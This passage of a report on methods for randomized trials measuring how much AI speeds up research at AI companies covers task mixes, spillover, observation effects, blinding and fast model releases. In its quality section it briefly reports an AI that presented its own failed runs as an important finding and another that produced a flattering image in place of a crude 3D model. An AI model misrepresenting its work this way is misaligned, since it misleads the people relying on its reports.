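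Where the value uplift falls in that range depends on how useful the extra coding is. In METR's illustration, the value of an engineer's work is the square root of the product of two kinds of output, so neither kind is worth much without the other. By that formula, the researcher's work before AI was worth √(10 × 10) = 10 for 20 hours. It is now worth √(40 × 10) = 20 for 17.1 hours. Her value uplift, measured per hour, is about 2.3.

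The range widens as AI improves at one kind of work. METR gives the example of an engineer who splits her day between documents and code. If AI doubles her coding speed, her value uplift is between 1.33 and 1.5. If AI makes her coding five times as fast, the range is 1.67 to 3. The choice of tasks could therefore matter more with each new model.

### Work worth doing only because it is cheap

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. One of the two researchers behind *Formal Uplift* began making personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. An app that would once have taken him months now took minutes, but he had hardly made any before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill show that, for such tasks, the gain in speed can overstate the gain in value by any factor. That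 fits METR's survey, where the median worker reported a larger gain in speed than in value.

Suppose the researcher in the example spends her 30 extra hours' worth of coding on dashboards, and each of those hours is worth a fifth as much as an hour of her other work. Her 17.1 hours then produce as much value as 26 hours did before AI, a value uplift of about 1.5. That is below the supposed minimum of 1.8 because she would have produced more value by doing more of her old work. METR's ranking assumes that people know where AI helps them and choose their tasks accordingly, but the developers in its 2025 trial often did not know where it helped them.

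Faster work at one stage may also add little value if the next stage cannot keep up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but also that a backlog of untested hypotheses was growing.

METR's own trials don't exactly match either row of the table. Developers listed tasks knowing that a coin toss would decide whether they could use AI, and METR thinks their tasks probably fell between the old mix and the new one. The uplift measured on such tasks may be closer to value uplift than a measurement on either mix would be, but nobody can tell how close.

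A regulator could have companies report the speedup for each kind of work separately, then calculate the overall uplift for both mixes itself. But the work within each category may have changed too. If AI makes today's routine coding 5 times as fast but would have made the routine coding of 2021 only twice as fast, the uplift on the old mix is 1.4, not 1.8. To measure this difference, the trial would need to include tasks like those of 2021. METR makes a similar criticism of Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who estimated AI's effect on the whole economy by applying the time savings from people's conversations with Claude to broad groups of tasks. The criticism is that people may have moved towards the tasks in each group that AI does best.

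### Faster, but is it as good?

A researcher who finishes early may have done worse work. In Epoch AI's test, a model running a pilot experiment limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A researcher in a productivity trial could catch such a mistake, but she might miss it.

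*Blind grading*, in which reviewers do not know which arm the work came from, could catch such mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing identifying data from the files, shuffling them, and using graders who have no other part in the trial. The graders should score both arms by the same criteria, fixed in advance, and the organisers should check how well the graders agree. Blind grading works better for code than for a research plan, whose quality may not be clear for months.

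The trial would then have to combine quality with time. Suppose tasks take three hours with AI and six without, but graders accept 70% of the work done with AI and 90% of the work done without it. If people have to start again whenever graders reject their work, and each new attempt has the same chance of acceptance, an acceptable result takes 4.3 hours on average with AI and 6.7 without. The speedup is about 1.6 instead of 2. If most rejected work needs only a small repair, the speedup is closer to 2, so it would be better to record how long repairs take.

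Partial marks can mislead. The best models in Epoch AI's test met 65% of the criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues say that such work would have been rejected or sent back if a person had handed it in. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models also fell short of the standard for employees. Graders in a trial should therefore report whether they would accept the work, as well as how many points it earns.

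Using AI models as graders would save money but is risky. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that opens finished work and inspects it as a client would, but concludes that human judges are still necessary. In one example, an AI used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture should have shown was crude and misshapen.

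### What the company would like the answer to be

A company may want a low figure if a high one would bring new rules, or a high figure if it is about to raise money from investors. It may be able to get either without falsifying anything. With the speedups in the example, the result passes 2 when routine coding makes up about 58% of the time that the tasks would take without AI. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold of 2 could fill half the trial with coding, and one that wanted to exceed it could use two thirds. Either could defend its choice as typical of some of its teams. Managers might also favor convenient tasks without meaning to. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that a company's support for a trial of its own product can subtly influence which tasks the researchers choose.

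One safeguard is for the company to register its plan before the trial begins. The plan would name the tasks or the method for choosing them, the grading criteria and a single main outcome. The company could not then quietly drop inconvenient tasks after seeing the times, or switch the main outcome from speed to quality because quality looked better. *Principles and Guidelines* points out that this helps only if people follow the plan and report any departures from it. Registration also would not stop a company from choosing a flattering mix of tasks at the start. For example, it could register a trial with half coding, follow the plan and report 1.8.

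Having an outsider draw the tasks would make that harder, but the company would still control the queue. Before the draw, it could give the routine coding to agents, leaving mostly work that requires judgement, or declare some projects too secret for an outsider to see. An unannounced draw would give the company less time to rearrange the queue. The regulator could also require it to list every task it withheld, with the expected hours, to see how much work was missing.

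The regulator would still have to decide which mix of tasks it wanted. A random sample of current tasks would reflect the work people do now that AI is available, so it would tend to give a higher estimate of the effect of AI assistance than a sample of the work they did before.

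## Contamination between arms and the effects of being observed

A trial can compare two arms fairly only if the coin toss that assigns one task to an arm doesn't affect how long any other task takes. Statisticians call this the *no-interference assumption*. In a trial of twenty tasks, it means that each task has two possible times, one with AI and one without. If the other tosses matter too, each task could have a different time for each of the 2²⁰ (more than a million) ways the coins can fall.

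In most drug trials, it is reasonable to assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, because taking a pill doesn't lower anyone else's blood pressure. This assumption fails at an AI company. A researcher on a no-AI task works in a codebase that AI largely wrote, reads notes that AI drafted, asks a colleague who has just asked a chatbot, and waits for the same reviewers and chips as colleagues who use AI. Even if she follows every rule, the time her task takes can depend on other people's use of AI.

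Paskov and colleagues call this *spillover*, and reserve "contamination" for people who use AI after agreeing not to. Both make the control arm a poor measure of work without AI, but a company can block a chatbot more easily than a colleague's advice. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. The company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Anyone working there without AI would still encounter a lot of AI output from colleagues.

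### Which way the result moves

A regulator wants to know how much faster research goes when everybody has AI than when nobody does. A trial inside a working company compares AI tasks with no-AI tasks while almost everyone else is using AI. That setting is roughly right for the AI arm but wrong for the control arm, so the error depends on whether other people's use of AI speeds up or slows down work done without it.

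If a task takes six hours when nobody has AI and three when everybody does, the true speedup is 2. The table uses made-up delays and savings to show what a trial of that task would measure.

| How other people's AI affects a no-AI task | Time without AI | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| It has no effect | 6 hours | 2.0 |
| The researcher reuses a tool that a colleague's AI wrote | 5 hours | 1.7 |
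| A colleague passes on an answer from AI | 5.5 hours | 1.8 |
| An AI reviewer finds her mistakes sooner | 5.5 hours | 1.8 |
| She has to fix code that a colleague's agent got wrong | 7 hours | 2.3 |
| She waits longer for a reviewer or for computing power | 7 hours | 2.3 |

AI help that reaches the control arm makes the measured speedup too small, while errors and queues make it too large. AI review is already common outside the AI companies. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five reviews on its platform involves an agent. A company could turn off AI review for the control arm's code, but then people would have to review it, which would lengthen the queue.

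METR thought its second trial's estimates were probably a lower bound, but a regulator could not assume the same of a trial inside an AI company, because congestion there might make the estimate too high.

Spillover can also happen within one person's work. When a coin toss determines whether AI is allowed on each task, a researcher may learn from AI on Monday how an unfamiliar software library works, then use that knowledge on Tuesday's no-AI task.

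### A longer queue for both arms

Good evidence of congestion comes from ordinary software firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of about 300 million work events, such as code submissions and calendar entries, from 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the paper compares those that had adopted them with those that had not yet. The timing was not randomly assigned, so the comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, probably for reasons unrelated to growth.

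After firms adopted coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished tasks rose so little that the increase could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent more code back for revision.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with newer data from 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that, in the revised version, the time from submitting a change to getting it approved rose by 56%. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself each grew by nearly 60%. The estimated rise in finished tasks is now about 14%, though the evidence for it is borderline.

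These figures do not measure how long code written without AI waited at firms where other people used agents, but it would normally join the same queue. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two to get through review when nobody has AI. When everybody has AI, writing takes three hours and review takes 56% longer, or 3.1 hours. The total falls from 8 hours to 6.1, so the company gets changes approved 1.3 times as fast.

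In a trial run while most of the company uses AI, changes from both arms spend 3.1 hours in review. Changes then take an average of 9.1 hours without AI and 6.1 with it, a speedup of 1.5. The review queue delays both arms equally, but the trial overstates the speedup because the control arm's extra delay would not exist in a company without AI. The error would be smaller if reviewers, once they reached human-written code, reviewed it as fast as they did before the company adopted AI.

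METR's 2025 trial did not count time spent waiting for a reviewer. Excluding that time in this example would give a speedup of 2, which accurately measures how much faster the code is written but is a poor guide to how soon the company can use it.

AI companies have similar bottlenecks. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down anymore. She said the delays now come from verification, code review and security, and singled out the shared systems that build and test each change. Computing power could be another bottleneck. If AI lets some researchers launch twice as many experiments, other researchers' experiments may have to wait longer for chips.

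### Keeping the arms apart

Paskov and colleagues interviewed sixteen trial specialists in the summer of 2025. The specialists' studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and biology was the most common subject. Only one of the sixteen worked at an AI company, so their methods mostly come from settings where AI was easier to keep out than it would be there.

They saw a particular risk of spillover in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people exchange information. They suggested scheduling the two arms at different times, or recruiting people who were unlikely to meet. Others proposed giving the control group restricted laptops, or blocking AI sites on the network. They also proposed monitoring the control group's AI use and removing people who broke the rules, although removing them can reintroduce the bias that randomization is meant to prevent.

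They also suggest an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without being penalised. At an AI company, an outsider would probably have to run the amnesty and keep the names of those who came forward from managers. The admissions would help to estimate how often people had broken the rules, even if the analyst kept every task in its assigned arm.

Several specialists thought it important to give people a reason to comply, instead of relying only on catching those who don't. Paying for good performance gives the control group a reason to cheat, so a company would do better to pay the same bonus to everyone who follows the rules, however fast they work.

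None of this stops a researcher from building on code that AI wrote last month. A company could give the control arm a copy of the codebase from before AI agents were common, but then the work would hardly resemble anyone's current job. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which short, tightly controlled studies separate the arms better but are less like real AI use.

### Randomizing whole teams

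If people mostly share code and advice within their own team, a company can assign whole teams to work with or without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way participants affect one another. Teams that review their own code would also have separate review queues, so the trial in the earlier example would measure something close to the true 1.3 instead of 1.5. Much of the queue probably does form within teams, because according to Woodruff, someone who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data.

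Assigning whole teams may also capture effects that individuals cannot produce alone. One person with an AI assistant cannot easily cancel the team's meetings or change who reviews what. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 organizations. Active users of an AI assistant spent about two hours less a week on email, but the experiment did not detect a broader change in how people divided their time among tasks.

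The drawback is that a trial of whole teams needs more tasks for the same precision. Tasks from one team tend to resemble each other, because the team shares a manager, a codebase and a way of working. Let r be the correlation between the times of two tasks from the same team, and σ² the variance of a single task's time. The average of m tasks from one team then has a variance of

(σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

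If a team's tasks were unrelated, r would be zero and the variance of their average would be σ² ÷ m. The additional variance arises because a team that is slow on one task is likely to be slow on others, so the errors cancel less when averaged. A trial that randomizes whole teams therefore needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many tasks to reach the same precision as a trial that randomizes independent tasks one at a time.

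If each team does 80 tasks and the correlation between tasks within a team (r) is 0.05, the required number of tasks grows by a factor of 1 + 79 × 0.05, or about 5. A team's 80 tasks then provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. METR's first trial had 246 tasks, and matching 246 independent tasks would take about 1,200 tasks from fifteen or sixteen teams.

Getting more tasks from the same teams would hardly help. A team's 160 tasks would give as much information as 18 independent ones, and no number of tasks from one team would give more than 1/r independent tasks' worth, which is 20 here. Adding teams would help much more, but a company has a limited number of teams that do similar work.

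The factor also depends heavily on r, which a company would have to estimate from its own records. With 80 tasks per team, an r of 0.01 gives a factor of 1.8 and an r of 0.1 gives 8.9. Forecasts of how long each task will take, like those METR collected, could reduce r by accounting for some of the differences between teams.

Teams could instead alternate between a month with AI and a month without it. Comparing each team with itself would remove the effect of lasting differences between teams. But code that AI wrote in one month would still be there in the next, so some of the contamination would return.

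One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that researchers could run cheaper studies when companies introduce new tools in phases, as they often do anyway, by comparing people who have a tool with people still waiting for it. An AI company could randomly choose which teams got a new model first. That would measure only the new model's advantage over the old one.

Spillover can remain even when whole teams are randomized, because teams share the company's chips and much of its code. To measure it, a company could allow AI on 20% of tasks in some randomly chosen teams and 80% in others, then compare only the tasks done without AI. If these took longer in the teams with more AI, congestion would be slowing them more than any benefit from other tasks' use of AI was speeding them up.

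### What happened at Hawthorne

The Hawthorne effect is named after Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago, where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927 to see whether better light made workers more productive. The workers were women who mostly assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire, and the experimenters told them about the changes. In the textbook version, output rose every time the lighting changed, even when the room became dimmer, because the workers responded to the attention.

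Nobody had formally analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and experts believed they no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The data did not show the famous pattern of output rising in response to lighting changes. The engineers always changed the lights on a Monday, and output rose on those days, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lights stayed the same. Output also fell when the experiments stopped for the summer, but the season is a better explanation than the loss of attention, because output also fell in rooms that had already left the experiment.

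Levitt and List did find weak evidence of a subtler effect. In one of their analyses, output was 3–4% higher while the experiments were running than before they began.

Most later research comes from health. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to look for such an effect, 12 of which provided at least some evidence of one. Among studies that measured whether people did something or not, taking part multiplied the odds that they did it by 1.17 on average, which would raise a share of 50% to about 54%. In the randomized trials alone, the figure was 1.06, with a confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.14, so there may have been no effect. The studies differed so much that McCambridge and colleagues doubt there is a single Hawthorne effect.

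An observation effect of a few percent would rarely matter to a regulator asking whether AI had doubled research speed. If people in only one arm took 4% less time because someone was watching, a true speedup of 2 would be measured as 1.92 or 2.08, depending on the arm. An effect this small could matter more for METR's 2025 slowdown, since the lower end of its interval was only 2%. A larger danger at an AI company is that the staff may care a great deal about the result.

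### Effort, rivalry and wanting a result

Observation can change behaviour in several ways, so *Research participation effects* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) proposes its title as a broad term for the biases that come from taking part in a study. In a productivity trial, the effect of observation depends on who changes their behaviour and why.

Being observed sometimes makes participants in both arms of a trial try harder. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, describe a trial of posters and pamphlets meant to encourage flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both arms while public health data showed a decline, which made them suspect that the trial itself had changed behaviour. In a productivity trial, extra effort in both arms largely cancels out, but not completely if some of the time is spent waiting for the AI.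 Suppose a task takes six hours without AI and three hours with it, including one spent waiting for an agent. If everyone cuts their own working time by 10%, the totals fall to 5.4 and 2.8 hours, and the measured speedup is about 1.9 instead of 2.

People in the control group may try harder because they feel slighted. This is the John Henry effect, named after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. Suppose a task takes three hours with AI and normally takes six without it. If researchers without AI set out to prove that they don't need it and finish in five hours, the measured speedup falls from 2 to 1.7. Working overtime would not change the hours recorded for each task, but it would raise the control group's total in a trial that counted tasks finished in a month. The control group could also become discouraged and slow down, which would make AI look better than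 it is.

Rivalry is less likely when every researcher does some tasks with AI and some without, because nobody is left out. Assigning whole teams to one arm best contains contamination, but it may increase rivalry because a team without AI can see that another has kept its tools. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests giving the control group access to AI after the study, which might reduce resentment. It also recommends recording idle time and how often people revise their work, to check whether one arm is trying harder.

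Staff who want a particular result are a bigger concern than staff who work harder because they are being timed. The extra effort may fade as people get used to the timing, but a wish to stay below a regulatory threshold could last as long as the threshold does. Adding more tasks would not remove the bias if most staff shared that wish, because their errors would all skew the results in the same direction.

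People can also distort a result without meaning to deceive anyone. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne describe a common explanation of the Hawthorne effect, in which people act on what they believe the researchers expect. At an AI company, they might act on what their managers expect. The organisers could make both kinds of distortion harder by keeping interim results from everyone at the company, so nobody there knew how close the estimate was to a threshold.

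### Hiding which model people have

Drug trials reduce these problems by *blinding*, or hiding from patients which arm they are in. That cannot work for a trial of AI against no AI, because participants know whether they have AI. The specialists Paskov and colleagues interviewed discussed blinding data analysts as well as graders. For example, an analyst could receive data for arms labelled A and B, and learn which one had AI only after finishing the calculations. This would stop the analyst from favouring one arm, but would not change how participants behaved.

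A trial that compares two models could blind the participants as well. The company could put an older and a newer model behind the same interface, remove their names and randomly assign one to each researcher. Researchers who didn't know which model they had could not slow down only when using the newer one, and would have no reason to try harder with it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends making the interfaces identical in any case, so that nobody mistakes the benefit of a better interface for that of a better model.

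Blinding participants to which model they are using might not work for long at an AI company, because staff know its models well and might recognise one by its speed, writing style or mistakes. The organisers could check by asking participants at the end to guess which model they had used. If 40 people chose between two models, about 20 should be right by chance, so 35 correct guesses would mean the blinding had failed.

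Whether a trial should be blinded depends on what the regulator wants to measure. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can treat people's expectations of AI as a distortion to remove or as part of how people really use it. Enthusiasm for a new model belongs in the estimate if it makes staff work faster every day, because it then speeds up the company's research, but not if it lasts only until the trial ends.

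A company could test how much knowing the model affects the results by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants which model they had. If the newer model's advantage was much larger among people who knew, their expectations or their wish for a particular result would account for the difference.

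## Whether a trial can finish before the tools change

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) counts eight upgrades to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models between February and September 2026. That is about one a month, not counting the company's Fable and Mythos models. METR's second trial began in August 2025, and Becker and colleagues reported on it six months later. By the time anyone reads the results of such a trial, researchers at an AI company have probably stopped using the tools it tested.

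Outsiders who test a model before its release have even less time. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and ten to Claude Opus 5.5. METR's summary of Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September (METR, 2026), and its summary of Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later (METR, 2026). By 23 September, METR had also assessed Mythos 5.2, which it considered a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026). Ten business days is enough to run benchmarks, but hardly enough to recruit people, train them and time their work.

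A slow trial is better at confirming that a company has crossed a threshold than at ruling it out, because new models are rarely worse than old ones. Suppose a regulator's threshold is a twofold speedup, and a trial of March's model ends in September. If the trial shows a threefold speedup, the company is probably still above the threshold. If it shows no speedup, that is little evidence that the company is still below the threshold, because its newer models may be better.

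### Eight weeks in a laboratory, eight months to a result

The delay is well documented for a trial in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, came in for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet.

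In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures.

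The paper came out on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session and six months after the last. Luca Righetti, one of its two senior authors, counted four new leading models launched during the trial. Findings of no clear effect go out of date fastest. Righetti still considers the trial's result informative because it surprised most experts and established how well novices do without AI, a baseline for later trials.

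Companies usually have between a few days and a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, so he accepts that a trial for every release may not be feasible. He proposes a separate series of trials outside the release cycle, perhaps two a year at first, which could test several models together. Companies would keep running benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials, more than money. This trial took four people over a year, including the time to design the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants. Adding another model is easy once the participants are in place.

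An AI company could prepare a trial faster because it already employs the participants, and its second trial could reuse the plan of the first. It could also finish sooner by using more people. METR's first trial took months to collect 246 tasks from sixteen developers, but 123 researchers doing two short tasks each could complete as many in a week. Adding people helps less with long projects, because a trial of six-week projects takes at least six weeks however many people join.

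Righetti thinks it can be acceptable to release a model before the next trial if the company can still tighten its safeguards afterwards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Tightening safeguards afterwards may not be enough for AI research, because a company could take a model away from its researchers after a worrying result but could not undo the research they had already done with it. The delay also matters more as research speeds up. If a company is progressing at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic on well-defined tasks, it makes a year's progress at the old pace in six months between trials. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

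A trial can also start too early. Righetti suspects that trials may understate what AI can do because people are slow to learn how to use it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have used one to help with troubleshooting. Researchers who start a trial on the day a model arrives won't know its strengths either. Giving them a month to learn first would make the estimate more realistic but delay the result by a month.

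### Freezing the tools or letting them change

A drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial, but an AI company can change its model at any time. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *intervention fidelity* for whether people receive the treatment described in the trial's plan. Of the nine problems the paper draws from its interviews with trial specialists, intervention fidelity is the only one it classes as specific to language models, with little precedent in other trials.

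One proposed solution is to keep using a saved version of the model until the trial ends. The result is then clear, because it measures the effect of one version in one period. But participants can't use anything newer, which gives them a reason to break the rules if a much better model appears. The company would also have to freeze the software around the model, such as the agent that edits files and runs commands, since updating it could also change how fast people work.

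Letting the tools change keeps the trial closer to normal work but makes it unclear what the trial has tested. Suppose a kind of task takes six hours without AI, four with the model available in the first month, and two with a new model in the second. If the tasks are spread evenly over both months, the average with AI is three hours, so the trial measures a speedup of 2, although the first model gave 1.5 and the second 3. An analyst who knows which version people used on each task can estimate the two speedups separately, but each estimate uses only half the data, so its confidence interval is about 1.4 times as wide. Participants in the laboratory trial could switch between models or use several at once, so the result describes the leading models of mid-2025 as a group.

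A release in the middle of a trial can also bias the result if participants choose the order of their tasks. Researchers who hear that a better model is coming might do their no-AI tasks first and save the AI-assisted ones until it arrives. If the old model gave a speedup of 1.5 and the new one gives 3, the trial would measure a speedup of 3 even though staff used the old model for half the period. To prevent this, the organisers could set a date for each task before randomly assigning it to AI or no AI.

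A model can also become unavailable during a trial. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, a US export control directive cut customers off from it for 19 days. Any outside trial of Fable 5 would have lost its AI arm. A trial plan should therefore state whether the trial will pause or switch to another model if this happens. The most useful arrangement for a regulator is probably a short trial that the company repeats often, keeping the tools fixed during each one, though this suits short tasks much better than long projects.

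### Testing one model against another

METR's fixed-task pilot of November 2026 avoided the refusals that had undermined its second trial, because nobody had to work without AI. Participants tried to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives a trained model further training. METR calculated a speedup of 1.8 from how long people with Fable 5 took to match the eight-hour result of people with Opus 4.6, a model about four months older.

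METR published the pilot as a research note, a format it uses for unpolished work that has had less review than its main research posts. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the method is workable than that the speedup was exactly 1.8. A company could run a similar trial within a week or two of getting a new model. Everyone does the same task, so the company would not need forecasts to correct for differences in difficulty. A computer can measure how fast the script runs. The company could also hide which model each person has, at least for a while.

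The size of the speedup depends on the target. Suppose people with the old model cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 30 in eight hours, while people with the new model reach 30 minutes in 4.4 hours and 20 minutes in eight. For a target running time of 30 minutes, the speedup is about 1.8. If people with the old model would have needed 32 hours to reach 20 minutes, the speedup for that target would be 4.

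Counting only active human work can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. A researcher might spend ten minutes instructing a capable agent, then leave it to write a script overnight. The trial would record ten minutes of work, but the company would have to wait until morning for the script. As agents work alone for longer, the measured speedup could become enormous without the company getting its results much sooner. A required trial should record both the hours people worked and the time from the start of the job to its completion.

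People can't repeat a fixed task as if it were new, because someone who has already sped up a script, for example, knows which changes worked. The next trial therefore needs different people or a different task. New participants may still learn the answers from colleagues, and published solutions may end up in the next model's training data. If the task changes instead, any change in the speedup could come from the new task. A fixed task may also become too easy to distinguish between good models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

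The LessWrong post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests having engineers do a fixed set of tasks with each new model, rotating the engineers between rounds. The no-AI comparison would be an estimate of how long each task would have taken a person in 2022. This would be cheap, but it relies on the kind of guess that sixteen experienced developers got wrong in METR's first trial.

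A large gain on one well-defined task may also fail to show up in ordinary work. Hua used the suspension of Fable 5 as a natural experiment, following 297 developers who had used the model, most of whom switched to Opus 4.8 during the suspension. Hua measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged within a week, and compared these developers with 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The Fable 5 users opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension and 5.2 after it.

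This doesn't contradict METR's pilot. Developers in Hua's study already had more than 90% of their pull requests merged, so there was little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who wrote them had merged 95% themselves, so a merge is weak evidence of quality. Hua's study also used a newer model as its baseline, Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 4.6. If people on METR's task had worked 1.3 times as fast with Opus 4.8 as with Opus 4.6, they would have worked only 1.4 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.8. A company that could choose both the baseline model and the measure could get almost any result it wanted, so a regulator would have to specify both.

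### Multiplying the steps

To estimate the total gain over several models, a regulator could try *chaining*, which means multiplying the results of successive trials. If three trials in a row each find that a new model makes people 1.5 times as fast as the one before, people with the newest model work 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times as fast as people with the first.

The uncertainty grows too. Suppose each trial has a standard error of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, which indicates how far chance is likely to move its estimate. Multiplying speedups means adding their logarithms, and if the errors are independent their squares add:

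standard error of the chain = √(0.15² + 0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.26

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 0.51 here. Converting back from logarithms means dividing and multiplying 3.4 by about 1.66, so the interval runs from 2.0 to 5.6. The table shows how the interval widens as the chain gets longer.

| Trials in the chain | Combined speedup | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
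| 1 | 1.5x | 1.1x to 2.0x |
| 2 | 2.3x | 1.5x to 3.4x |
| 3 | 3.4x | 2.0x to 5.6x |
| 6 | 11.4x | 5.5x to 23.4x |

With a trial every six months, it would take three years to reach the last row. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they cover only chance within each trial. If every trial overstated the speedup by 10%, three chained together would overstate it by 33%. The true effect may also differ from one trial's people and tasks to the next. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* models a case where the effect of AI varies as much between trials as effects in medicine and economics do. In that case, repeats of METR's 2025 trial could have found anything from a 55% fall in time to a 193% rise, even with no progress in AI. With much smaller variation between trials, a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, the interval for the chain of three would run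 from 1.4 to 7.9.

A company could avoid most of this by comparing every new model with the same old one. A single trial that found a speedup of 3.4, with the same standard error of 0.15, would have an interval from 2.5 to 4.5. But the company would have to keep the old model running, and its researchers would lose practice with it. After a few years they might object to using it as strongly as many developers now object to working without AI. METR expected such selection effects to get worse as models improved.

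Neither method measures the first step, from no AI to the first model in the series, and that step may be the largest. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of thirteen models or to no AI. Participants earned a flat fee for each acceptable task, so their basic pay per minute measured their speed. Access to a model raised it by 81%. A year of progress in models cut the time per task by about 8%. At that rate, three years of new models would make people about 1.3 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times from having AI at all.

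The 8% figure is hard to apply to an AI company. Merali's participants used chatbots on tasks that took 26 minutes on average, and the models helped less with tasks that required other software. Merali also treated the no-AI group as if it had used a model from November 2022, so the 8% may partly reflect the gain from having AI at all. METR's pilot found a much larger gain from only a few months of progress.

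The design is still useful because it tests several generations of models at once, on the same tasks, alongside a group without AI. Each model can therefore be compared directly with no AI, without chaining together results from separate trials. An AI company could occasionally add a small no-AI group to a trial of short tasks and use the result as a baseline for later comparisons between models. People who would refuse to give up AI for a month might do without it for half an hour, though the result would not cover long projects.

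### Turning a release into a trial

Instead of stopping work for a trial, a company could randomize the order in which its teams get a new internal model.

1. Before the model is ready, each team lists what it plans to do over the next month.
2. A draw gives half the teams the new model at once, and the others keep the current one for three weeks.
3. An outsider compares what the two groups finish in those weeks, how long it takes and how good it is.
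4. Everyone gets the new model.

Nobody loses a tool they already have. Teams do their usual work, so the trial can compare the value of that work as well as its speed. Frequent releases help, because each one allows another trial. Hua's analysis of five ordinary upgrades found no significant rise in merged work, but developers had chosen for themselves whether to switch. Random assignment would remove that weakness.

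The main drawback is the delay. If the new model makes a team 1.5 times as fast, a team that waits three weeks for it loses a week, because it could have done the same work in two weeks with the new model. A company racing its competitors would want to keep the wait short. But early teams need some of that time to learn the model, and three weeks is too short to show its effect on long projects. Waiting teams might also put off their hardest jobs until the new model arrived. They would then finish more jobs during the wait because those jobs were easier, which would make the new model look less useful than it was. The lists from the first step would help an analyst notice this.

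Teams that get a model may not use it much. In the first three days after Fable 5's release, 82% of the pull requests in Hua's group mentioned it, but 27% did in the two weeks after access returned. The company should therefore record use as well as access.

A company could also weaken the requirement by splitting a large improvement into many small updates, none of which counted as a new model. A regulator could respond by requiring the company to compare its current version every six months with the one its staff were using six months earlier.

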